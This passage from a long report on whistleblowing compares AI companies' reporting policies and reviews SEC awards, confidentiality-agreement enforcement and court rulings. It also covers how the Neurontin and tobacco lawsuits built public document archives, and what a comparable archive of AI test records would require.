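| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework; its broader misconduct policy is internal | 5.7 | No deadlines for acknowledging or answering reports |
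| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | 5.6 | Full policy is private |
| OpenAI | Full policy | 5.4 | No appeal against the outcome |
| Meta | Summary in its code of conduct | 4.7 | No stated exception to non-disparagement clauses |
| xAI | A brief statement that staff may go to government agencies | 1.0 | No specific protection for AI safety reports |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. Missing information counts as zero, so a low score can mean a poor policy or a secret one. Google DeepMind's high score rests largely on its own survey answers, including full marks for protecting responsible disclosures to the media. An employee would be unwise to rely on those answers when deciding whether to call a reporter. The institute also seems to have made at least one mistake. It gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's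 policy describes a hotline through which the company can reply to people without learning who they are.

OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and expanded it from three pages to 13 in January 2026. The company now handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. If an employee reports misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of a safety policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. If an employee raises a safety concern, such as a gap in testing, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous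 to release may therefore learn only that the right executives have considered the matter.

Employees may go to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling OpenAI first, but the policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct, with limited exceptions under European law. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's survey answer. Asked about external disclosures, including to accredited journalists, the company ticked the box for "full" protection, though its note with the answer referred only to government agencies. The institute also gave OpenAI zero for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies, months before the company dismissed the three researchers in a dispute over such contacts.

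Anthropic began publishing its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The policy covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that sets out the tests and safeguards its models need. Staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. The reports go to the executive in charge of the framework, who was then the co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive (AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025)). The executive knows the framework best and is well placed to understand a report, but may also have approved the decision it criticises. A revision in February 2026 added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

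Meta was still writing rules for reporting AI risks when it answered the institute's survey. All such reports would eventually reach its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. The institute judged that Meta's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams undermined its reasonable written policies, and employees would surely give more weight to her case than to a code of conduct.

None of the nine companies scored any points for measuring how well its reporting system works, for example by tracking retaliation or asking people who reported whether they were satisfied. Some large companies outside this group, including Siemens and Volkswagen, publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. When AIWI campaigned for AI companies to publish their policies, one company, which AIWI has not named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

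Workers may be unable to enforce even a good policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that OpenAI's new policy at least partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but warns that such promises generally create no legal rights unless the company says they do, and that employment contracts often disclaim them.

### Getting advice before reporting

People who report wrongdoing usually start inside the company. According to SEC figures cited by AIWI, 75 percent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had the victims in 95 percent of documented retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups, so they don't give the odds of retaliation. An employer also can't easily punish someone for going to a regulator if it doesn't know they did. Still, the figures are a good reason to see a lawyer before raising a serious concern,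 even with a manager.

An employee should get advice from an independent lawyer, because the company's lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no general duty to pass a complaint to the government. An independent lawyer can read the employee's contract and equity terms, work out which law might protect a report, and advise on who should receive it and which documents to leave alone. The conversation is normally privileged, so the employee can describe the problem before deciding what to do.

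Several organisations help workers who want to speak up. Whistleblower Aid, which represented Frances Haugen, provides lawyers who prepare disclosures to the authorities. The Signals Network, which has supported the content moderator Daniel Motaung, also helps with psychological care and personal safety, which whistleblowers may still need after a legal case ends. AIWI refers AI workers to free lawyers and offers grants towards their defence. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information, and insiders help choose the experts. An engineer could use it to find out whether a test result is alarming or routine before risking their career over it.

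AIWI has also collected the stories of six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous ones. It credits one with influencing online safety laws in the European Union and Britain, and another with contributing to a recall of two million vehicles. These cases show that speaking up can work, but a collection of notable disclosures is little help in judging how often it does.

Psst.org, a non-profit co-founded by the lawyer Jennifer Gibson, tries to solve a different problem, which is that nobody wants to be the only one to speak. AI workers in any country can store information in its online "safe" (Developments Today's *Whistleblowing Goes Global*). The idea resembles an information escrow, a method that some American universities have used for reports of sexual assault. A typical escrow works like this:

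1. A worker writes down what they know and deposits it in encrypted form.
2. The deposit stays sealed until someone else reports the same problem at the same organisation.
3. Lawyers then contact each depositor separately and ask whether they want to go further.
4. If they agree, the lawyers combine the accounts, remove identifying details and take the result to a regulator or a journalist.

Suppose five engineers know that a company hid a failed test, and three of them make deposits. Managers can still work out that the source is one of the five, so matching gives the engineers only limited anonymity. It helps their credibility more, because the company can no longer blame a single disgruntled employee. It also means that none of the three has to go first.

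Matching cannot help the only person who knows about a problem, and it may take too long when the danger is urgent. Depositing confidential files could also breach a contract, even if nobody opens them. A worker in that position would do better to take the evidence straight to a lawyer, which federal trade-secret immunity allows if the worker suspects a violation of law.

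## Finance: paying for tips and banning contracts that block them

An employee who suspects a company of misleading investors can report it to the SEC anonymously and collect a share of any penalty, and no confidentiality agreement can lawfully stop them from reporting. Someone worried about a dangerous AI model usually lacks these options. Congress built the SEC system in two stages, each after a financial disaster that somebody had warned about.

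### From Enron to Dodd-Frank

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, told its chairman she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Within days, one of Enron's outside lawyers advised the company on the risks of dismissing her and noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron went bankrupt that December. The public learned of the warning only in January 2002, when a congressional committee released it.

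Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July. It forbade listed companies to punish people who report suspected shareholder fraud and required their boards to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for complaints about accounting. A worker who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Labor Department, originally within 90 days and now within 180, and can move the case to a federal court if the department takes too long. The remedies include reinstatement and back pay, but the law professor Richard Moberly found that only 3.6 percent of complainants won at the initial stage in the act's first three years.

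The 2008 financial crisis exposed a different weakness. Starting in 2000, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos sent the SEC evidence that the investment manager Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, but the agency failed to uncover it before Madoff confessed in December 2008. The SEC could already pay for tips about insider trading, but in two decades it had paid a total of less than $160,000 to five people.

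The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended whistleblower rewards to all kinds of securities violation and made the rewards far larger. It let whistleblowers sue for retaliation directly in federal court and recover double their lost pay. The Act also barred employers from forcing Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims into private arbitration. That ban would not have kept Sarah Wynn-Williams out of arbitration with Meta, because Meta was bringing its own claim for breach of contract.

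### From a tip to an award

The programme works like this:

1. A worker submits a tip through the SEC's online form. They can leave their name off if a lawyer submits it for them, though the SEC must learn who they are before it pays.
2. SEC staff decide whether to investigate. The worker may help them by explaining complicated transactions or naming witnesses and documents.
3. If the SEC wins or settles a case with sanctions of more than $1 million, it posts a notice on its website. The worker then has 90 days to claim an award.
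4. Staff recommend an award or a denial, which the worker can contest, and the commission makes the final decision.
5. Successful claimants share between 10 and 30 percent of the money the SEC actually collects. It comes from a fund financed by penalties, so neither taxpayers nor the defrauded investors pay.

Suppose the pendant-alarm company misled its investors, and the engineer sent the SEC the test log that proved it. If the SEC ordered the company to pay $12 million and collected $9 million, the award would have to be between $900,000 and $2.7 million. Since 2020 the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent when that amount is $5 million or less, so the engineer would probably receive $2.7 million. A lawyer charging a third of the award would take $900,000 of that.

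The engineer could lose the presumption by waiting too long to report, taking part in the deception or giving the SEC little help. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records eight awards reduced for unreasonable delay and four for the whistleblower's involvement. In another case, the whistleblower saved investigators a great deal of time but was paid nothing when the award was made, because the SEC had not collected any money.

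The $1 million threshold excludes many smaller cases. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Someone who had reported either firm would have received no reward from those penalties.

### Who gets paid

The SEC's payments to whistleblowers vary greatly from year to year. Sadoudi (2026), in *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, cites nearly $600 million for 2023. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports that payments recovered in the year to September 2026, though they stayed far below the 2023 total.

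| Fiscal year | Individual awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | More than $255 million |
| 2025 | 48 | More than $60 million |
| 2026 | 65 | More than $158 million |

The average award in 2026 was about $2.4 million, but few whistleblowers got anything close to that. Three people accounted for nearly 90 percent of the first $88 million the SEC awarded that year, according to Whistleblower Network News. Most claimants get nothing. In fiscal 2025 the SEC turned down 275 people, almost six for every one it paid. Common reasons were that investigators had never used the person's information or had asked for it before the person volunteered it.

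The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. The same pair had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Staff have to sort through all of these, and a good tip can get lost. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025, but this doesn't stop someone who sends large numbers of tips and never claims an award.

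Lawyers screen some of the tips, since a firm paid only when its client wins has little reason to submit a weak one. Alexander Platt, a law professor who obtained award records through freedom of information requests, found that a disproportionate share of the money went to clients of a small group of lawyers who appear repeatedly, some of them former SEC officials. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, is now a partner at a firm that represents whistleblowers, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). These lawyers may simply choose better cases and present them better. But a worker none of them will represent may have a harder time getting the SEC's attention, even with good evidence.

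Awards often arrive years after the tip, because the SEC must finish its case and then judge the award claims, and they also depend on how many cases it brings. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026), 22 percent fewer than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. The agency had also cut its staff by 17 percent in fiscal 2025, according to Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents employees. For someone deciding today whether to risk a career, the chance of a reward therefore depends partly on the enforcement policy of officials several years from now.

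### Contracts that block reports

A reward is little use to someone who believes a contract forbids them to claim it. In 2011 the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from impeding direct communication with its staff about a possible securities violation. The ban covers "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement" to impede such communication.

The first case, in 2015, was against KBR, an engineering company. KBR made witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement that they could be dismissed for discussing the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC fined KBR $130,000, although it knew of nobody whom the statement had stopped from coming forward and of no instance in which KBR had enforced it. A company can therefore break the rule without carrying out its threat, which weakens one possible answer to the complaint OpenAI staff made to the SEC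 in 2024.

Later fines were much larger. In 2023 the hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over confidentiality agreements with no exception for reports to the SEC. To collect deferred pay, sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees had also had to declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency.

The case closest to AI was against Two Sigma, an investment firm that trades using computer models. By March 2019 its employees had recognised weaknesses in some of those models that could hurt clients' returns, but the firm did not fix them until August 2023. Its exit agreements, like D. E. Shaw's, also made departing employees state that they had not complained to the government. In January 2025 Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties for both failings, so the amount doesn't show what the penalty for the exit agreements alone would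 have been.

D. E. Shaw and Two Sigma were privately owned, so the rule also covers unlisted companies. But it is limited to securities law. A company can comply by adding a sentence that permits reports to the SEC and still forbid staff to tell a journalist or an outside evaluator that its AI model failed a safety test.

### Two Supreme Court rulings

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations. The company fired him before he had told the SEC. He missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he sued under Dodd-Frank. In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 against him (SCOTUSblog, *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*). The Court held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have given information to the SEC, because that is how the law defines a whistleblower.

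Sarbanes-Oxley still protects people who report internally at listed companies, but its deadline is short, whereas Dodd-Frank generally allows at least six years to sue. Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) warned that the ruling could encourage employees to bypass their managers and go straight to the SEC. Yet the SEC may increase an award for someone who used the company's own channels. Its rules also treat a worker who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days as having reported to the SEC on the earlier date. This helps with the award but does not protect the worker from dismissal between the two reports. At a privately owned AI company, where Sarbanes-Oxley often does not apply, the worker could be most at risk during that time.

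The second ruling helped workers. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports were independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, he complained to his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint. The bank says it cut his job, along with thousands of others, to save money. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not proved that UBS acted with retaliatory intent.

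In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), a worker must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that anyone bore them ill will. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer, as it does under California's whistleblower law. A manager can therefore break the law by dismissing a whistleblower, even one they like, because colleagues will no longer work with someone who reported them.

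Murray has still not been paid. The Second Circuit threw out the verdict again, by two votes to one, in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The majority objected that a whistleblower's report might lead a company to ask a lawyer about the risk of being sued before dismissing them, which would affect how the dismissal came about without helping to cause it. Several other appeals courts have used the wording the majority rejected, so a worker's chances may depend on where they sue.

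The decision cost Murray his $903,300 verdict and $1.77 million towards legal bills, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time (Claims Journal, 2025), nearly 14 years after he lost his job.

### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

The best-known evidence on who uncovers corporate fraud comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010), which traced who revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

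This is well below the nearly 40 percent that Katyal cites for employee tips. Her figure probably includes staff stealing from their employer, which colleagues can easily notice and managers want to hear about. Fewer employees report wrongdoing by the company itself, and the study suggests that retaliation is why. Of the employees whose names became known, 82 percent said they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties significantly changed.

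Rewards seemed to lead more employees to expose fraud. In healthcare, where an older law rewards people who expose fraud against government programmes, employees uncovered 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The sample also leaves out every fraud that nobody detected, and it predates the SEC's rewards. Even so, the gap is large, and it is hard to think of another explanation for most of it.

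### What the public finds out

A programme can be good at catching fraud but give the public very little information. Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to protect whistleblowers' identities, so the agency removes identifying details from its award orders, including the company's name. Its report for 2025 describes people who shared an award of more than $4.5 million for revealing "their employer's misrepresentations concerning an investment project", but it doesn't identify the employer or explain what the project involved.

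Outsiders usually learn about the wrongdoing only if the SEC brings a case, and then they get the agency's summary rather than the underlying documents. If the SEC takes no action, they may never learn that anyone complained. The public knows about Frances Haugen's complaints against Meta because she also went to Congress and the press. Workers who go only to the press cannot claim an award, so they have a financial reason to report to the SEC, where the process is more secretive.

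The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission collected Enron's emails while investigating whether the company had manipulated electricity prices in California and neighbouring states, and put them online in 2003. Academics cleaned up the collection and distributed a version with about half a million messages from roughly 150 people, mostly senior managers.

Researchers have used the emails ever since, often for purposes unrelated to the investigation. They have tested email-sorting software, mapped influence inside the company and studied how people write at work. In 2015 Felienne Hermans and Emerson Murphy-Hill extracted more than 15,000 spreadsheets from the attachments and found errors in 24 percent of those with formulas. AI developers have trained language models on the messages. Because no whistleblower selected the emails to prove a point, they also record ordinary working life, which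 the Facebook Papers cover much less well.

The original release of Enron's emails exposed Social Security numbers and personal messages from people who had nothing to do with the fraud and had not agreed to the release. The distributors later deleted some messages at employees' request, but could not recall copies that others had already downloaded. A regulator could avoid much of this harm by removing personal material and waiting until a case had ended before publishing. Dodd-Frank does not require the SEC to publish whistleblowers' documents in this way.

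## Pharmaceuticals and tobacco: how internal papers became research archives

The SEC normally does not publish what a whistleblower sends it. A whistleblower who uses the False Claims Act files a lawsuit instead, and the complaint and some of the evidence can later become public. David Franklin sued the drug company Warner-Lambert under the Act in 1996 over its epilepsy medicine Neurontin, and researchers were still publishing findings from the company's internal documents 16 years later. Many of those documents are in a library at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which had already fought a cigarette company in court for the right to keep that company's leaked documents.

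### Suing on the government's behalf

Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes the government three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A private person can bring the case, under a procedure that the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* sets out:

1. The person files a complaint and gives the government nearly all the evidence they have. The court keeps the case secret, even from the company, for at least 60 days, and can extend this.
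2. Officials investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If they decline, the person may continue alone.
3. If the case succeeds, the person normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds, or 25 to 30 percent if they continued alone.

The act gives people a reason to approach the government before the press. Once someone has filed a suit, no other private person can sue over the same facts, and courts generally dismiss suits that repeat allegations already in the news, unless the person suing was an original source of the information. An employer that retaliates must give the worker their job back and pay them double their lost wages.

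Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Healthcare accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments that year. But the government has not collected all of this money. The total includes a $1.6 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen that was still on appeal, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

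Because the claim belongs to the government, officials can end a case against the whistleblower's wishes. In September 2020 Brook Jackson joined Ventavia, a contractor that ran three sites in Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial. She repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were breaking trial rules, then contacted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ventavia dismissed her the same day, about two weeks after she started, saying she was not a "good fit". She sued, and the government first declined to take over the case, then intervened to end it, arguing that it lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit in November 2026 and rejected her retaliation claim (Willett (2026), in *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson*). The decision did not settle whether her account of the trial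 was accurate, but it prevented her from using this lawsuit to obtain the companies' records.

The act itself is being challenged as unconstitutional. In September 2026 another appeals court rejected the argument that whistleblowers who sue are government officers and need a formal appointment. It left open whether the president has enough control over them, and Morgan Lewis expects the Supreme Court to take up such questions soon (*Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions*, 2026).

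### Neurontin

The FDA approved Neurontin in December 1993 only for use alongside other epilepsy drugs. Doctors may prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, known as off-label uses, but its manufacturer may not promote them. Franklin was a medical liaison at Warner-Lambert's Parke-Davis division, a job that is supposed to involve answering doctors' scientific questions. According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004), the company promoted off-label uses through its liaisons, who often claimed expertise they did not have.

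Franklin could sue because Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, was paying for prescriptions it should not have covered. Like Frances Haugen's lawyers, he had to present a concern about harm as a financial claim.

The investigation found that Warner-Lambert had paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings" that involved little consulting, some of them trips to Hawaii or the Atlanta Olympics. It also paid doctors to let sales representatives sit in on patient visits. When one speaker planned to make unfavourable remarks, the company planted people in the audience to ask helpful questions. It promoted Neurontin for bipolar disorder even though a placebo had worked at least as well in a study. The company chose not to seek approval for the new uses because it feared that generic versions of Neurontin would then compete with the successor it was developing.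 By the end of the 1990s, nearly nine in ten prescriptions were for unapproved uses, according to UCSF's *Drug company documents, now on web, reveal hidden marketing campaign* (2006).

In May 2004 Warner-Lambert agreed to plead guilty to two criminal charges and pay $430 million. This consisted of a $240 million fine, $152 million for Medicaid's losses and $38 million for harm to consumers and a programme to correct the marketing. Franklin received about $24.64 million, nearly eight years after he sued. The charges concerned events before Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, but papers from later lawsuits extended to 2002.

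### What the papers revealed

*Narrative review* (Steinman, Bero and colleagues, 2006), the first major study of the court papers, covered about 8,000 pages, mostly from 1994 to 1998. One researcher read all of them and colleagues checked a selection, refining their list of marketing methods as they went. They found that Parke-Davis had used activities doctors considered independent, including accredited courses and research, to sell the drug. The company had invited important customers to take part in studies, paid firms to write journal articles and planned to suppress unfavourable results. The researchers warned that the plaintiff had submitted most of the documents, so the evidence might be incomplete.

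A later group had better material for judging the science. Insurers and consumers had sued Pfizer to recover what they had spent on Neurontin, and Pfizer had to hand over its trial protocols and internal research reports. A protocol is the plan researchers write before a trial, and it includes the primary outcome, the main measurement for judging whether the drug works.

Naming the primary outcome in advance prevents a company from choosing whichever result looks best. Suppose researchers test a useless drug on 20 independent measurements, each with a 5 percent chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A company that picks its primary outcome after seeing the results can therefore often report a success even if the drug does nothing.

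In 2009 Vedula and colleagues compared the protocols with the articles that followed. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, eight of the 12 published trials reported a primary outcome that differed from the plan. The protocols had named 21 primary outcomes, of which 11 were published as primary outcomes, four were published as secondary outcomes and six were not published at all. The articles also introduced 12 new primary outcomes. Journal readers could not have noticed these changes without the protocols.

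The company's emails and memos help to explain why this happened. Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012) examined more than 20,000 pages in *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*. Before running trials, the company had compared the expected profits from seeking FDA approval with those from a "publication strategy" of spreading results through medical journals. A 1996 assessment of Neurontin for migraine recommended the publication strategy and advised publishing the results "if positive".

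According to an internal report from February 2000, one trial in nerve pain failed. Two journals later rejected an article about the trial. Meanwhile, a medical writing firm had drafted a review that pooled selected data from this trial with data from four others. The review, published in 2003, claimed an overall benefit and did not acknowledge the firm.

Pfizer said it was "untrue" that it had tried to mislead doctors, and objected that the 2009 study came from a report written for litigation (ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*). The investigators on one of the trials also denied improperly changing their primary outcome (Gordh, Jensen and Kalso (2010), in *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin*). Their objection might change the count by one but would not change the overall pattern. In 2010 a federal jury in Boston found for the insurer Kaiser, which won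 about $142 million from Pfizer after the court tripled its damages.

Lawsuits also opened company files on other drugs. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2008, researchers who had read Merck's papers as paid consultants to patients' lawyers reported that people working for the company had drafted studies and then recruited academics to appear as authors. One draft had "External author?" in place of a name. The papers also indicated that Merck's marketing staff had designed one trial largely to get doctors used to prescribing Vioxx. Merck disputed these conclusions. *What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents*, a review of such research, lists Vioxx among six drugs for which internal company papers exposed selective reporting or undisclosed side effects.

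### What it cost the people who sued

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they could identify in 17 drug cases settled between 2001 and 2009, including the Neurontin case. Twenty-two of them had worked for the company they sued. Eighteen of these insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally, and 12 had their complaints dismissed and were ordered to do as they were told. Only six of the 26 had set out to use the False Claims Act. Most of the others had seen a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had sued because family or friends encouraged them.

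The cases took nearly five years on average. Fifteen of the 26 whistleblowers actively helped investigators, for example by secretly recording colleagues. One described being fitted with a recorder in an FBI agent's unheated car at a motorway rest stop before an 8 a.m. meeting. Sealing the complaints was supposed to hide the whistleblowers' identities, but some were obvious suspects because they had already complained internally.

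Eighteen insiders described pressure from their company, ranging from being assigned impossible sales territories to threats and offers of money. At least eight suffered severe financial losses. Thirteen of the 26 reported stress-related illness. Only two insiders still worked in the drug industry after their cases settled.

All 26 received money, with a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees, but most thought it was little compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. Still, 22 felt that what they had done was important. All 26 said the reward had not motivated them, though Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge that people may give that answer because it sounds better.

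The Drug and Device Law Blog (2010) complained that the "study" merely summarised conversations with 26 people. The study does leave out the companies' side, and its figures can't be used to calculate the general rate of retaliation. But the sample contains only whistleblowers who won, so those whose cases failed probably fared worse.

### The tobacco papers

The San Francisco collection began with a leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's internal papers. A Kentucky court ordered him not to disclose them. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at UCSF, who gave it to the university library. The set held 1,381 documents, according to *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* (Glantz, 2025). In one, from 1963, the company's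 top lawyer wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Its chief executive had told Congress in April 1994 that he did not believe nicotine was addictive.

Brown & Williamson sued to get the papers back. The court ruled for the library, and California's Supreme Court refused to hear the company's appeal. The library first let people read the papers in its archive room, then issued them on disc and finally put them online.

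Lawsuits by the states then produced far more documents than any employee could have copied. Minnesota's 1998 settlement required the tobacco companies to place millions of documents in two depositories, in Minneapolis and Guildford, England, and keep them open to the public for ten years. That November, 46 other states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, under which the main American companies had to publish their litigation documents on their own websites. The agreement also paid for a new anti-smoking foundation, now called Truth Initiative, which funded a permanent archive at UCSF, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. The archive opened in 2002 with about 40 million pages.

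British American Tobacco had not signed the states' agreement and did not have to put anything online. Researchers from San Francisco and London got grants to copy its Guildford depository, and the library added that collection in 2008. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the leading cigarette companies had misled the public for decades. The companies had to keep releasing litigation documents until 2021, and three of them agreed to pay $6.25 million to improve public access (Medical Xpress' *UCSF to receive tobacco papers, funding to improve public access* (2011)).

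The Neurontin papers became the core of a drug industry archive at the same library in August 2006, with seed money from Thomas Greene, Franklin's lawyer. By May 2025 the whole library held 24.2 million documents, including papers from the opioid, chemical, food and fossil fuel industries. States have continued to add to it through settlements. According to *Truth Tobacco Industry Documents*, a settlement with several states supplied some of the library's papers from the e-cigarette company Juul.

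### How historians read them, and who pays

A historian can search the tobacco papers by word and follow an idea from a consultant's proposal to the finished campaign, over decades and across rival companies. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* uses these papers to reconstruct how cigarette companies prepared for an expert committee on less harmful tobacco products. The committee had invited the companies to contribute. The papers show that lawyers and consultants planned the messages to suit the companies' commercial interests, and that the companies were satisfied with the committee's final report.

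Such a large collection makes it easier to tell a company's policy from one employee's suggestion, which was a problem for readers of the Facebook Papers. A historian can check whether anyone approved or paid for a proposal. But the papers are still a selection. Companies handed over what lawyers had asked for in particular lawsuits, prepared the original index records themselves, and withheld some papers as legally privileged. In 1998 a Minnesota court found that they had abused this privilege and made them release about 39,000 more documents. A judge later rejected a similar privilege claim by Meta over its research on teenagers.

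Settlements can also keep company documents secret. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* lists five drugs, including the diabetes medicine rosiglitazone, whose files on ghostwriting were still under court seal when the paper was published. Outsiders can sometimes get a seal lifted. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* describes how the journal *PLoS Medicine* and the New York Times persuaded a court to release about 1,500 documents on the hormone treatment Prempro. If the archive holds no damaging documents on a drug, its manufacturer may have been honest, or it may have settled early and kept its files closed.

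The people who know these papers best have often worked for one side in court. Steinman and two of his co-authors were unpaid expert witnesses for Franklin. Greene, the lawyer, co-wrote the 2012 Neurontin study, whose documents came from an expert report for the plaintiffs. The advertising historian Richard Pollay began advising in tobacco cases in the 1980s and continued for 20 years, according to Calisphere's *UC San Francisco Library, Industry Documents Library*. Cigarette companies have also paid historians, many of whom testified that the public already knew smoking was dangerous.

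This is a reason to check the work, but excluding these researchers would leave few people able to do the research early, because experts in a lawsuit often see the internal documents years before anyone else. An open archive lets others examine the same pages. Checking is easiest for a comparison such as Vedula's, since anyone with the protocol and the article can see whether the primary outcome changed. It is harder to tell whether a historian has quoted a typical memo or the worst one.

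### What an AI archive would need

Litigation forced the companies to hand over papers that no employee had selected, but it did not guarantee publication. Publishing the Neurontin papers depended on public court files and on Pfizer agreeing to waive confidentiality for the later documents. The tobacco settlements required the companies to make their papers public. UCSF then hosted the archive permanently and provided lawyers willing to defend it, while the settlements, foundations and Greene's gift paid for the work. Harvard already hosts FBarchive, but no settlement requires Meta to give it further documents. States that settle with AI companies could demand such a requirement.

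Emails alone would not be enough. The Neurontin research reports were valuable because they usually came with the trial protocol, later amendments, the analysis plan and the statistical output. For an AI system, the equivalent would be:

- the test plan, dated before the test, with the result that would count as a failure;
- the exact version of the model, its hidden instructions and any safeguards in use;
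- every input, output and score, including those from failed or abandoned tests;
- the instructions given to the people who labelled the data or rated the answers;
- alerts from monitoring systems, and the record of who approved the release.

Suppose the pendant-alarm company's test plan named missed falls as the main measure, but its published report gave only the average time to answer a call. An archive with the plan and the full log would reveal the switch, as the protocols did for Neurontin, even if the emails never mentioned it.

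Researchers may also need to run the old model again, because logs cannot show how it would have responded to new questions. That requires the model's weights and working software to run it, which are much harder to preserve than a scanned memo. Nobody should put the weights of a dangerous model online, and test conversations may contain users' secrets, so such an archive would need a secure reading room as well as a public website. Papers describing a training method could stay closed until the method was no longer useful to competitors. The Enron emails show why archivists should remove staff's personal messages before publication.

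The hardest part of building a similar archive for AI may be keeping the records long enough. The tobacco companies still had papers from the 1930s when the states sued them. AI companies produce enormous logs and have ordinary reasons to delete them, including cost and users' privacy. American companies must generally preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, but by then the record of an early test may be gone. An AI archive would therefore depend on a duty to keep test records from the day of the test.

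## Aviation: confidential incident reports, union agreements and Boeing

Aviation reporting programs aim to catch mistakes before they cause a crash, whereas company papers usually reach an archive years after the harm. The person who knows most about a mistake is often the one who made it, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has given up some of its power to punish people who report their own errors. This works well for errors by pilots and mechanics. But before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the FAA did not find out what Boeing's staff knew about a flaw in the plane.

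### Reporting to NASA

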